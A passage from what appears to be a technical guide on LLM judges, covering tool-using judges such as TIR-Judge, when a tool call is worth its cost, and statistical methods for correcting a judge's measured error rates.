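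2. Tools: each selected tool runs once per answer. The fact checker follows SAFE, so it splits the answer into claims and searches for each one. The code tool can write tests and run the program. A separate maths tool recomputes calculations, because the ordinary code tool worked badly on maths in early trials.
3. Decision: a model reads both answers and all the tool results, gives its reasons and picks the better answer.
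4. Fallback: if no tool looks useful, a plain judge without tools decides. If tools look useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the plain judge and the tools.

Early prototypes left more of these decisions to the model, and they were much less reliable.

The researchers compared the system with several plain judges. Some had a simple prompt that only asked which text was better. Another, ArenaHard, had a long prompt that also told GPT-4o to write its own answer to the question.

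Existing test sets were too easy to show an improvement, so the researchers made three new ones. For long factual answers, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, and planted one to three errors in one of the two answers. For code, they paired the stored solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For maths, they took 116 school problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve and paired its wrong answer to each with the right one. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 maths problems.

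| Answers | Plain judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

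The largest gain was on competition programs, where the plain judges chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. Guessing would score about 50%, so something must have drawn the judges to the wrong programs. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured the style of their own family of models. Running the code overrode that preference. On pairs of programs by the same author, the plain judges would probably do better and the gain from tools would be smaller.

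On the hard school problems, the system agreed with the answer key only about 56% of the time, and the plain ArenaHard judge beat every version with tools. GPT-4o had failed all of these problems, and the wrong answer in each pair was its own. If GPT-4o misunderstands a question, it will probably write a program that makes the same mistake, which will then confirm the wrong answer. RewardMATH doesn't select problems this way, which may be why the tools helped much more there.

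### When a better prompt does as well

On long factual answers, adding tools raised GPT-4o's score by 18 points with a simple prompt but only 2 points with the ArenaHard prompt. The system with tools fell back on GPT-4o without tools in only 2.2% of these pairs, so it scored about 80% with either prompt. The gain therefore depended mainly on how poorly GPT-4o scored without tools.

The longer prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, although it contained no new facts, so GPT-4o must already have known many of the facts it needed. For example, two of the answers describe the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one giving it eight storeys and the other nine. A judge that first writes its own description has to recall the number, and can then notice a difference it could easily miss if it only looked for the better text. A search also finds the number, but it adds information only if the judge couldn't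 recall it.

A developer should therefore improve the prompt before adding tools, then measure the tools against the improved prompt. Three non-expert human graders also did worse than the tools here. They agreed with the answer key in 77% of the pairs where they picked a winner and called 18% of the pairs a tie.

Tools can also make a good judge worse. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the plain GPT-4 judges already chose the correct program more than 97% of the time, and adding tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from running the code caused the drop. A judge this accurate can gain at most 3 points from a tool, but it can lose far more if the tool writes a faulty test or the program fails for an unrelated reason.

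### When the system picks the wrong tool

To test the system where tools aren't needed, Findeis and colleagues ran it on 1,554 pairs from the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges. The system fell back on the plain judge in 73.9% of cases and used a tool in the rest. Agreement fell by at most about 2 points for any plain judge, so the fallback limited the loss.

The researchers then read 30 pairs from this set where the system had used a tool and reached the wrong verdict. In 9 of them, it had picked the wrong tool. In a typical case, the prompt was a dangerous request that should have been refused, but the system sent both responses to the fact checker and preferred the harmful one because its facts were more accurate. In 18 of the 30 pairs, the plain judge was also wrong, so the tool had failed to fix an existing weakness. In 6 of those 18, the system had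 also used an unsuitable tool on a safety prompt.

All 30 of these errors come from tasks the tools were not built for, so they are weak evidence of how often a tool fails on programs or calculations. They do support the researchers' advice to give each tool a narrow domain and run it only where it is very likely to help.

Access to tools isn't enough by itself to improve a judge. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search but none of the system's rules, its agreement didn't notably improve on any of four test sets. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often stopped following the required output format, and many of its replies contained no usable verdict.

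### Training a judge to run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to decide for themselves when to run code. Their judge, TIR-Judge, has a Python interpreter but no web search. It works in a loop. It writes some reasoning $r$, then a program $c$, and the interpreter returns the output $o$. After $k$ rounds, the record of the judgment is

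$$s_k = (r_1, c_1, o_1, \dots, r_k, c_k, o_k).$$

The judge reads this record before continuing, so the output of one program can change what it checks next. It stops when it gives a verdict.

The training data contain 26,361 items, each with a prompt and two or more answers whose ranking is known. They include kinds of task where code often helps and kinds where it rarely does:

| Kind of prompt | Items |
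|---|---|
| Maths | 8,036 |
| Code | 6,472 |
| General helpfulness | 4,000 |
| Other reasoning | 3,590 |
| Instructions that a program can check | 3,263 |
| Safety | 1,000 |

Some of the rankings come from people. For many of the maths, reasoning and instruction prompts, open models wrote the answers and a program checked them against an answer key or the instruction. The researchers removed training prompts that overlapped with the test sets.

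During reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward for each attempt:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \times \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

Here $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. In single grading, a right verdict means that the better answer gets the higher score. $R_t$ is 1 if all the judge's programs run without errors and it makes no more than three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, $R_f$ also requires that the judge use no tool. The last factor, $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$, is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This gives three possible rewards:

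| Prompt | Verdict | What the judge did | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Wrong | Anything | 0 |
| Maths | Right | Ran one program without errors | 1 |
| Maths | Right | Ran a program that crashed | 0.1 |
| Safety or chat | Right | Only reasoned | 1 |
| Safety or chat | Right | Ran a program | 0.1 |

Multiplying by $R_c$ means the judge gets no reward for tidy code that leads to a wrong verdict. Without the rule for chat and safety prompts, a judge that got full reward for running code on maths prompts could learn to run it everywhere, even though no program can settle whether a message to a grieving friend is kind or whether a model should refuse a request. CoSineVerifier, the small science matcher, got a bonus for using tools during training. That makes sense when most questions need a calculation, but it would be a poor incentive on a mixed set of prompts.

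The rule is crude because it depends on the prompt's category, not on whether code would help. A chat prompt can contain a word limit, for example, and a program counts words better than a model does. The reward is also the same for one call as for three. The researchers instead encouraged short checks when they chose examples for the model to imitate, preferring those with brief reasoning or few calls.

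TIR-Judge has two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill is first trained to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and starts with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the trained model's successful attempts and repeat the process. Training the 8B model this way cost about $690, compared with $340 for TIR-Judge-Distill.

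### What training changed

The base model was Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. The table gives pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The benchmark covers exam questions (MMLU-Pro), competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). RM-R1 is a larger judge that other researchers trained to reason without tools.

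| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 73.8 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool but no training | 72.0 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 76.6 | 94.0 | 58.5 | 68.8 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| RM-R1 32B, no tool | 79.8 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tool | 68.8 | 85.5 | 58.1 | 86.5 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
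| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool | 73.1 | 87.5 | 60.2 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

Giving Qwen3-8B the interpreter without training it barely changed the average. Training then raised the average by ten points, with the largest gains on IFEval and MBPP-Plus. In single grading, the tool lowered the untrained model's average from 61.1 to 56.7, mostly because its IFEval score fell from 57.4 to 34.0. Crashes can't explain much of this drop, since only about 5% of the untrained model's programs had syntax errors and none failed while running. The model may have written programs that ran but checked the wrong thing, or it may have misread their output. After training, the single-grading average was 70.3.

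Part of the ten-point gain comes from the model's practice at judging rather than from running code. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained a version on the same data with the interpreter switched off. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the one without it did slightly better on chat and safety prompts.

RM-R1 32B, a larger judge that runs no code, beats TIR-Judge on every subset except IFEval, where TIR-Judge leads by 17.5 points. A big enough model can apparently do most of the mathematics in MATH by reasoning, but counting and checking exact formats are still much more reliable in code. TIR-Judge also trails on MBPP-Plus, even after its gain from training, which is more surprising because it could run these programs. However, it has no tests, so it has to work out the expected outputs itself and can easily get them wrong.

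Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about three points from the tool without any such training, so a stronger model can make better use of an interpreter from the start. But on the other five benchmarks in the study, the tool lowered Gemini's pairwise accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Xu and colleagues attribute some of these losses to a limit on the number of calls, because Gemini sometimes kept calling the interpreter and never finished its judgment.

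A trained judge can also help choose among a model's answers to the same problem. In one test, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. It solved 3 problems with a single attempt and 4 by majority vote. When TIR-Judge-Zero 8B picked the answers through pairwise comparisons, the total rose to 13, compared with 8 for RRM-7B, a judge that reasons without tools. For the thinking version of Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model, TIR-Judge-Zero picked 25 correct answers, one fewer than majority vote.

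### What code adds and what it can't supply

One of the IFEval prompts asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. It must be in English and in capitals throughout, and the letter O must appear at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a short program to check both answers. Its main steps amount to this:

```python
for response in (response_a, response_b):
    print(response.count("O"), response == response.upper())
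```

Answer A has 58 Os and is all in capitals. Answer B has 60 Os but contains some lower-case letters. TIR-Judge checked both answers with a program and correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B checked them by reading. It counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, marked both as all in capitals, and concluded that both had too few Os. It then chose B because it wrongly judged 20 to be more than 23. The program did the counting and the capitals check exactly, where reading is unreliable, and left only a trivial comparison.

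No program of this kind could tell a judge who won an election. RewardBench 2, in which a judge has to find the best of several answers, has separate scores for different subjects:

| Judge | Instructions | Maths | Factuality | Average of all five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 45.6 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 82.9 | 69.7 |

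Xu and colleagues emphasise that their small judge reaches 96% of Claude Opus 4's average, but it leads by 9 points on maths and trails by 18 on factuality. The factuality gap doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, because Claude Opus 4 is a much larger model and probably knows more facts. A fairer comparison is with the base model, Qwen3-8B without the tool. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B improved on it from 67.0% to 75.3% on reasoning questions, but only from 65.4% to 66.0% on knowledge questions. A judge that lacks the facts to grade an answer needs a reference answer or a search.

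### Later judges with tools

In a sample of 34 judges with tools, You and colleagues found that running code and searching were the most common uses. They describe four ways in which these judges select a tool:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The type of question determines the tool | VerifiAgent matches the tool to the type of reasoning |
| Missing evidence | The judge searches only if its current evidence is too weak | TALE and OpenReward look up facts when memory isn't enough |
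| Earlier results | Each result influences the next check | CodeVisionary inspects running programs, their code and web pages |
| Active probing | The judge creates a new test or acts in the environment | A judge operates an app to see whether a task is complete |

You et al. also collected scores on three benchmarks of paired answers, and ran the judges on their own where no published score existed. This selection compares judges with and without tools. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors when the style of the answers varies.

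| Judge | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent, with Qwen3-8B | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Think-RM 7B | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM-7B | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 7B | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

The JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge comes from Xu and colleagues. The survey gives 66.7, which matches their result for a smaller 4B version in single grading. With the corrected score, TIR-Judge is the strongest judge in the table on all three benchmarks. The other two judges with tools do worse than all three text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so the survey's finding that tools do not help uniformly still holds. The judges are also different models with different training, and the benchmarks mostly reward reasoning about the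 text the judge is given, so they are a weak test of searching for missing evidence.

Text-only judges from 2026 have beaten all of these scores on JudgeBench. In Subramanian's test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% on 350 JudgeBench pairs by reasoning alone, so even a perfect tool could add only about 5 points.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) trains two checkers, both of which can run Python. One follows a solution from the question to its conclusion, and the other works back from the conclusion to see whether it meets the question's requirements. The version without tools clearly outperforms the base model, and adding tools improves it further. As with the ArenaHard prompt, much of the gain comes from a better checking procedure.

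### A rule for deciding

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes asking three things about any tool call: whether it is necessary, whether it helps and whether it is worth its cost. The paper deals with language models in general, and it warns that searching can add noise and delay and can give different results from one run to the next. For a judge, a short formula can combine these considerations. For one kind of question, let

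- $e$ be the share of verdicts that the judge gets wrong without the tool,
- $f$ the share of those wrong verdicts that the tool corrects,
- $b$ the share of right verdicts that the tool turns into wrong ones,
- $V$ the cost of a wrong verdict, and
- $c$ the cost of using the tool once.

The tool is worth using if

$$V\,[\,e f - (1 - e)\,b\,] > c.$$

Suppose a tool corrects 60% of wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of right ones. If the plain judge is wrong 30% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.30 × 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.145, or 14.5 points. If the judge is wrong only 5% of the time, accuracy falls by 1.75 points, so the tool would do harm even if it were free. Solving the inequality for $e$ gives the error rate above which the tool pays for itself:

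$$e > \frac{b + c/V}{f + b}$$

If a wrong verdict costs $1 and a call costs $0.02, this threshold is 0.07 / 0.65, or about 11%.

Findeis and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On competition programs, the plain ArenaHard judge was wrong in 62% of pairs and tools raised its accuracy by 34 points, so they must have corrected at least 55% of its errors. On simple programs, a fall of 9 points from 97% would mean that the tools made at least 9% of its correct verdicts wrong.

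To find $f$ and $b$, the developer has to run the judge with and without the tool on the same human-marked answers, then count the verdicts the tool corrects and the ones it spoils. Accuracy scores from before and after aren't enough. If the tool corrects 24 verdicts out of 200 and spoils 6, it probably helps. If it corrects 8 and spoils 5, the difference could easily be chance. Each kind of question should be counted separately, because a tool that helps with calculations may do harm on safety prompts.

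The choice of plain judge also affects the cost of each additional correct verdict. If checking a pair of long factual answers costs $0.50, a gain of 18 points works out to about $2.80 per additional correct verdict. With the better prompt, the gain is only 2 points, which raises that cost to $25.

Skipping tool calls can also save money, but the saving has to be weighed against the cost of any extra wrong verdicts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models with tools tend to call them even when they can answer directly. Its method, Probe&Prefill, cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, though it was tested on agents doing tasks, not on judges. If a judge that made one call per answer saw the same cut in calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, it would save 38 calls and make 1.7 more wrong verdicts per 100 answers. That would be worthwhile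 only if a wrong verdict cost less than about 22 times as much as a call.

For some questions, the developer can decide in advance whether the judge should use a tool. Counting words with a program takes very little compute and rarely makes a verdict worse, so a program should do it every time. A program has nothing to check in a poem or a refusal. The judge only needs to decide when the type of question is unclear or its first evidence is too weak, and the number of tool calls it can make should be limited. If it reaches that limit, a search finds nothing, or a program crashes for a reason unrelated to the answer, the judge should give the verdict it would have given without tools or pass the case to a person.

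## Measuring the judge's remaining errors

A judge makes different mistakes once it has references or tools, so the developer has to measure its error rates again on the finished system, even after an earlier audit. As in that audit, overall accuracy can hide a failure on the few cases that matter most. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of LLMs checked BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, but the panel flagged only 1.7% of all pairs, so it missed more than two thirds of the faulty ones while still looking accurate overall.

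### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Freeze the judge's model, prompt, references and tools. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the judge on data separate from the human-labelled sample. Otherwise the judge will probably look better on that sample than it is elsewhere.
2. Divide the questions into easy and hard ones, starting with the earlier split by whether the judge can answer them itself. If references have removed most of that difference, use whatever still causes errors, such as answers that need a unit conversion.
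3. Draw questions at random within each group, taking more hard ones than their share of the benchmark. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts them poorly.
4. Give the experts the reference and any source documents, but hide the judge's verdicts. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose this kind of independent grading as the last stage of choosing a judge, though they haven't yet carried it out. The experts should be free to challenge the reference. If they and the judge both follow a faulty answer key, the test will count their shared mistake as agreement.
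5. Have two experts label each answer independently and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Compare the experts' labels with the judge's final verdicts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most of the single decisions in a multi-step judge can be right while the way they combine is wrong.
7. Report both error rates for each group, with the number of answers behind each.

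The groups need separate rates because a sample with extra hard questions no longer resembles the benchmark. Take a benchmark in which 20% of the questions are hard:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 80% | 20% |
| Candidate's answers that are wrong | 10% | 60% |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 40% |

The judge is reliable on easy questions but accepts two in five wrong answers on hard ones. A developer could not see this difference from the overall share of wrong answers accepted, which is 26% across the whole benchmark and 35% in the labelled sample if half of its questions are hard.

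### How many answers people must label

For an error rate $e$ measured on $n$ answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

Measuring a rate of about 20% to within 10 points requires $n$ to be at least 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1², or 62. A margin of 5 points requires 246. If the rate is near 50%, a margin of 10 points requires 96, which agrees with the margin of about ±10 points that *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives for 100 cases.

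For the false acceptance rate, $n$ is the number of wrong answers only. In the example above, 60% of the answers to hard questions are wrong, so experts would have to label about 103 answers to find 62 wrong ones. For easy questions, where only 10% of the answers are wrong, they would have to label about 620. The estimate for easy questions will therefore often have to be rougher.

A sample of 100 can therefore look more informative than it is. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write bug-finding programs, compared Claude Opus 5 as a judge with the majority vote of three human raters on six samples of 100 cases. The judge agreed with the raters on 92.7% of all 600 cases, with a kappa of 0.85. In one sample, it agreed with them on 95 cases, but the raters had put only 22 cases in the smaller of the two classes, and the judge got 3 of those wrong, an error rate of 14% with a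 95% interval from about 5% to 33%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 30 human labels per condition. This may be enough to begin correcting an average score, but if 28% of the answers are wrong, 30 labels cover only about eight wrong answers, which is too few for a useful estimate of the false acceptance rate.

### Correcting a measured score

With both error rates in hand, a developer can correct the candidate's score. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share $1 - r$ of the correct answers and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so it marks as correct a share

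$$p = \theta(1 - r) + (1 - \theta)\,a = a + \theta\,(1 - a - r).$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides and dividing by $1 - a - r$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - r}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires $a + r$ to be below 1. If the sum is 1, the judge accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so its score contains no information about $\theta$.

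The two kinds of error cancel out when $\theta = a/(a + r)$. The raw score is too high when $\theta$ is below that point and too low when it is above. For a judge with $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, that point is 75%.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for a judge given reference answers. Its benchmark includes questions about fire-safety law that the public sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o graded its own answers against the official ones. Two of the researchers graded the same answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents.

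| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

These are shares of all cases, so they have to be converted into error rates first. The false acceptance rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 0.032, and the false rejection rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 0.15. The corrected score is

$$\theta = \frac{0.621 - 0.032}{1 - 0.032 - 0.15} = 0.72.$$

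Someone who mistook 0.9% and 10.8% for the error rates would get 0.69 instead.

The result exactly matches the human score of 72.0% because the error rates and the raw score come from the same data. The formula has only reversed the arithmetic, so the match is not evidence that the correction would work on other answers.

Most of the judge's errors in the table were false rejections, which happened mainly when the official answer was short and the candidate gave more specific details. The prompt told the judge to treat the official answer as the standard, and adding a note on which extra details are acceptable might prevent some of these errors. The rare false acceptances included generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible. The two human graders had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, and the table implies a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and the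 humans.

Choosing answers by the judge's verdict would distort these rates. Grading 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers would have given a false rejection rate of about 22% instead of 15%, because rejected answers would make up half of that sample but only 38% of the full set. Weighting the results back to the real proportions before calculating the rates corrects this.

### When borrowed error rates mislead

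The correction is useful when people have labelled some answers and the judge has graded many more, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Suppose a judge marks 62% of answers correct and has a false rejection rate of 5%. If its false acceptance rate $a$ is 20%, the corrected score is 0.42 / 0.75, or 0.56. If $a$ is 50%, the corrected score is 0.12 / 0.45, or 0.27. The false acceptance rate can realistically differ this much between easy and hard questions, so a developer who measures $a$ on easy questions and applies it to a hard benchmark could report double the true score.

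Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest a correction for judges whose error rates depend on a known feature, such as the length of the answer. The developer groups the answers by that feature, estimates the judge's error rates in each group, corrects each group's score, and averages the corrected scores. If the groups are easy and hard questions, for example, the average should weight each group by its share of the benchmark, not its share of the labelled sample.

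A judge's error rates can also differ between candidates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using two judges. It summarised each judge by $J = 1 - a - r$, the denominator of the correction. On biology, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, making it nearly useless for grading Gemma.

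The table shows several estimates of Gemma's lead, in points. "Shared rates" means one set of error rates for both candidates, and "separate rates" means a set for each. PPI++ is another correction, explained below.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared rates | Separate rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
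| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared rates made every comparison worse. The formula explains why. If two candidates have raw scores $p_A$ and $p_B$ and share the same rates, the corrected gap is

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{1 - a - r}.$$

Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 widens the gap between the candidates' scores without reversing it, so if the raw scores put the wrong candidate ahead, the corrected scores will put it further ahead.

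Using separate error rates for each candidate removes this problem, but it requires labels for each candidate, and the resulting estimates can be very imprecise when $J$ is small. On biology with Mistral Large, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++ is a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{lab}}).$$

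Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the labelled sample that people marked correct. The bracket is the difference between the judge's scores on all the answers and on the labelled ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For a poor judge, $\lambda$ falls towards zero, so the result approaches the human estimate $\bar{Y}$. PPI++ came closest to the truth on maths and identified the right leader on biology, but it exaggerated the lead.

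Fiedler prefers PPI++ with separate labels for each candidate, while Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula, but they have different situations in mind. PPI++ needs the labelled answers to be a fair sample of the candidate's answers. The older formula still works if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers, as long as $a$ and $r$ stay the same. A developer who can label a random sample for each candidate should probably use PPI++, applied within each difficulty group if hard questions are over-represented. The older formula suits a fixed labelled set if a spot check on the new candidate gives similar error rates.

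### When human labels alone are better

A developer with enough money for 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those 200 answers that people marked correct. Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

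$$\frac{1}{(1-a-r)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,r(1-r)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge grades, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled set. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers. The other two depend on human labels, and the factor in front magnifies everything when the judge is poor.

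This table applies the formula to 200 human labels, assuming that half the answers are correct and that the judge grades a practically unlimited number of answers. The human labels alone would give a margin of error of ±6.9 points.

| False acceptance and false rejection rates | Margin of error, corrected judge |
|---|---|
| 5% each | ±3.4 points |
| 10% each | ±5.2 points |
| 14.6% each | ±6.9 points |
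| 20% each | ±9.2 points |

If the two error rates are equal, the judge must therefore be right more than 85.4% of the time on both correct and wrong answers to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. At exactly 85.4%, it only matches their precision when half the answers are correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time gives a more precise estimate when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, human labels alone are more precise, because a very high or low score varies little between samples.

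Lee and colleagues then measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it for estimating GPT-4's win rate, so meeting the condition depends on the task as well as the judge. Both benchmarks measure preferences, and a judge that instead compares factual answers with checked references can have much lower error rates and may meet the condition more easily.

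By this formula, and with the error rates in Chae and colleagues' table, the judge of fire-safety answers would make the estimate of the candidate's accuracy more precise only if it graded more than about seven answers for each human label. A developer with 200 labels and 800 answers to judge would get a more precise estimate from the labels alone.

Correcting for a judge's errors with too few labels can also make a good ranking worse. In another test, Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, estimating each judge's errors separately for each model. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the ranking exactly matched the human one.

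| Judge | Share of data used to estimate errors | Raw ranking right | Corrected ranking right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was usually right already, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. With four times as many labels, the correction helped. The raw ranking did worse in the last row, probably because GPT-4.1 had fewer answers left to grade.

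### Why repeated runs and panels keep shared errors

Running a judge several times costs less than collecting human labels, but it measures only consistency. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLM judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97.

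| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average score compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 9.5 points too high |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate judge. Both judges are small, older models, and they graded the general quality of answers from GPT-2, a very weak model. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about frontier judges, but any judge can make the same mistake consistently.

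A majority vote over several runs makes a judge more consistent. This reduces random errors but makes an error that occurs in most runs even more likely. If a judge grades an answer correctly in 80% of runs, the majority of five independent runs will be right 94% of the time. But if the judge has learned a wrong date and rejects the correct answer in 90% of runs, the majority will reject it 99% of the time.

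A panel of different models helps only when their errors differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those shared errors, the judges chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

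Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of frontier judges gained little over a single judge because the judges' errors overlapped. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with an average of 92% for the individual judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right on 68%, below the judges' average of 71%.

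References and tools can fill a gap in knowledge that a whole panel shares, but a wrong reference can mislead every member at once.

Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges grading 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once. The margin of error should therefore depend on the number of pairs, not the number of votes.
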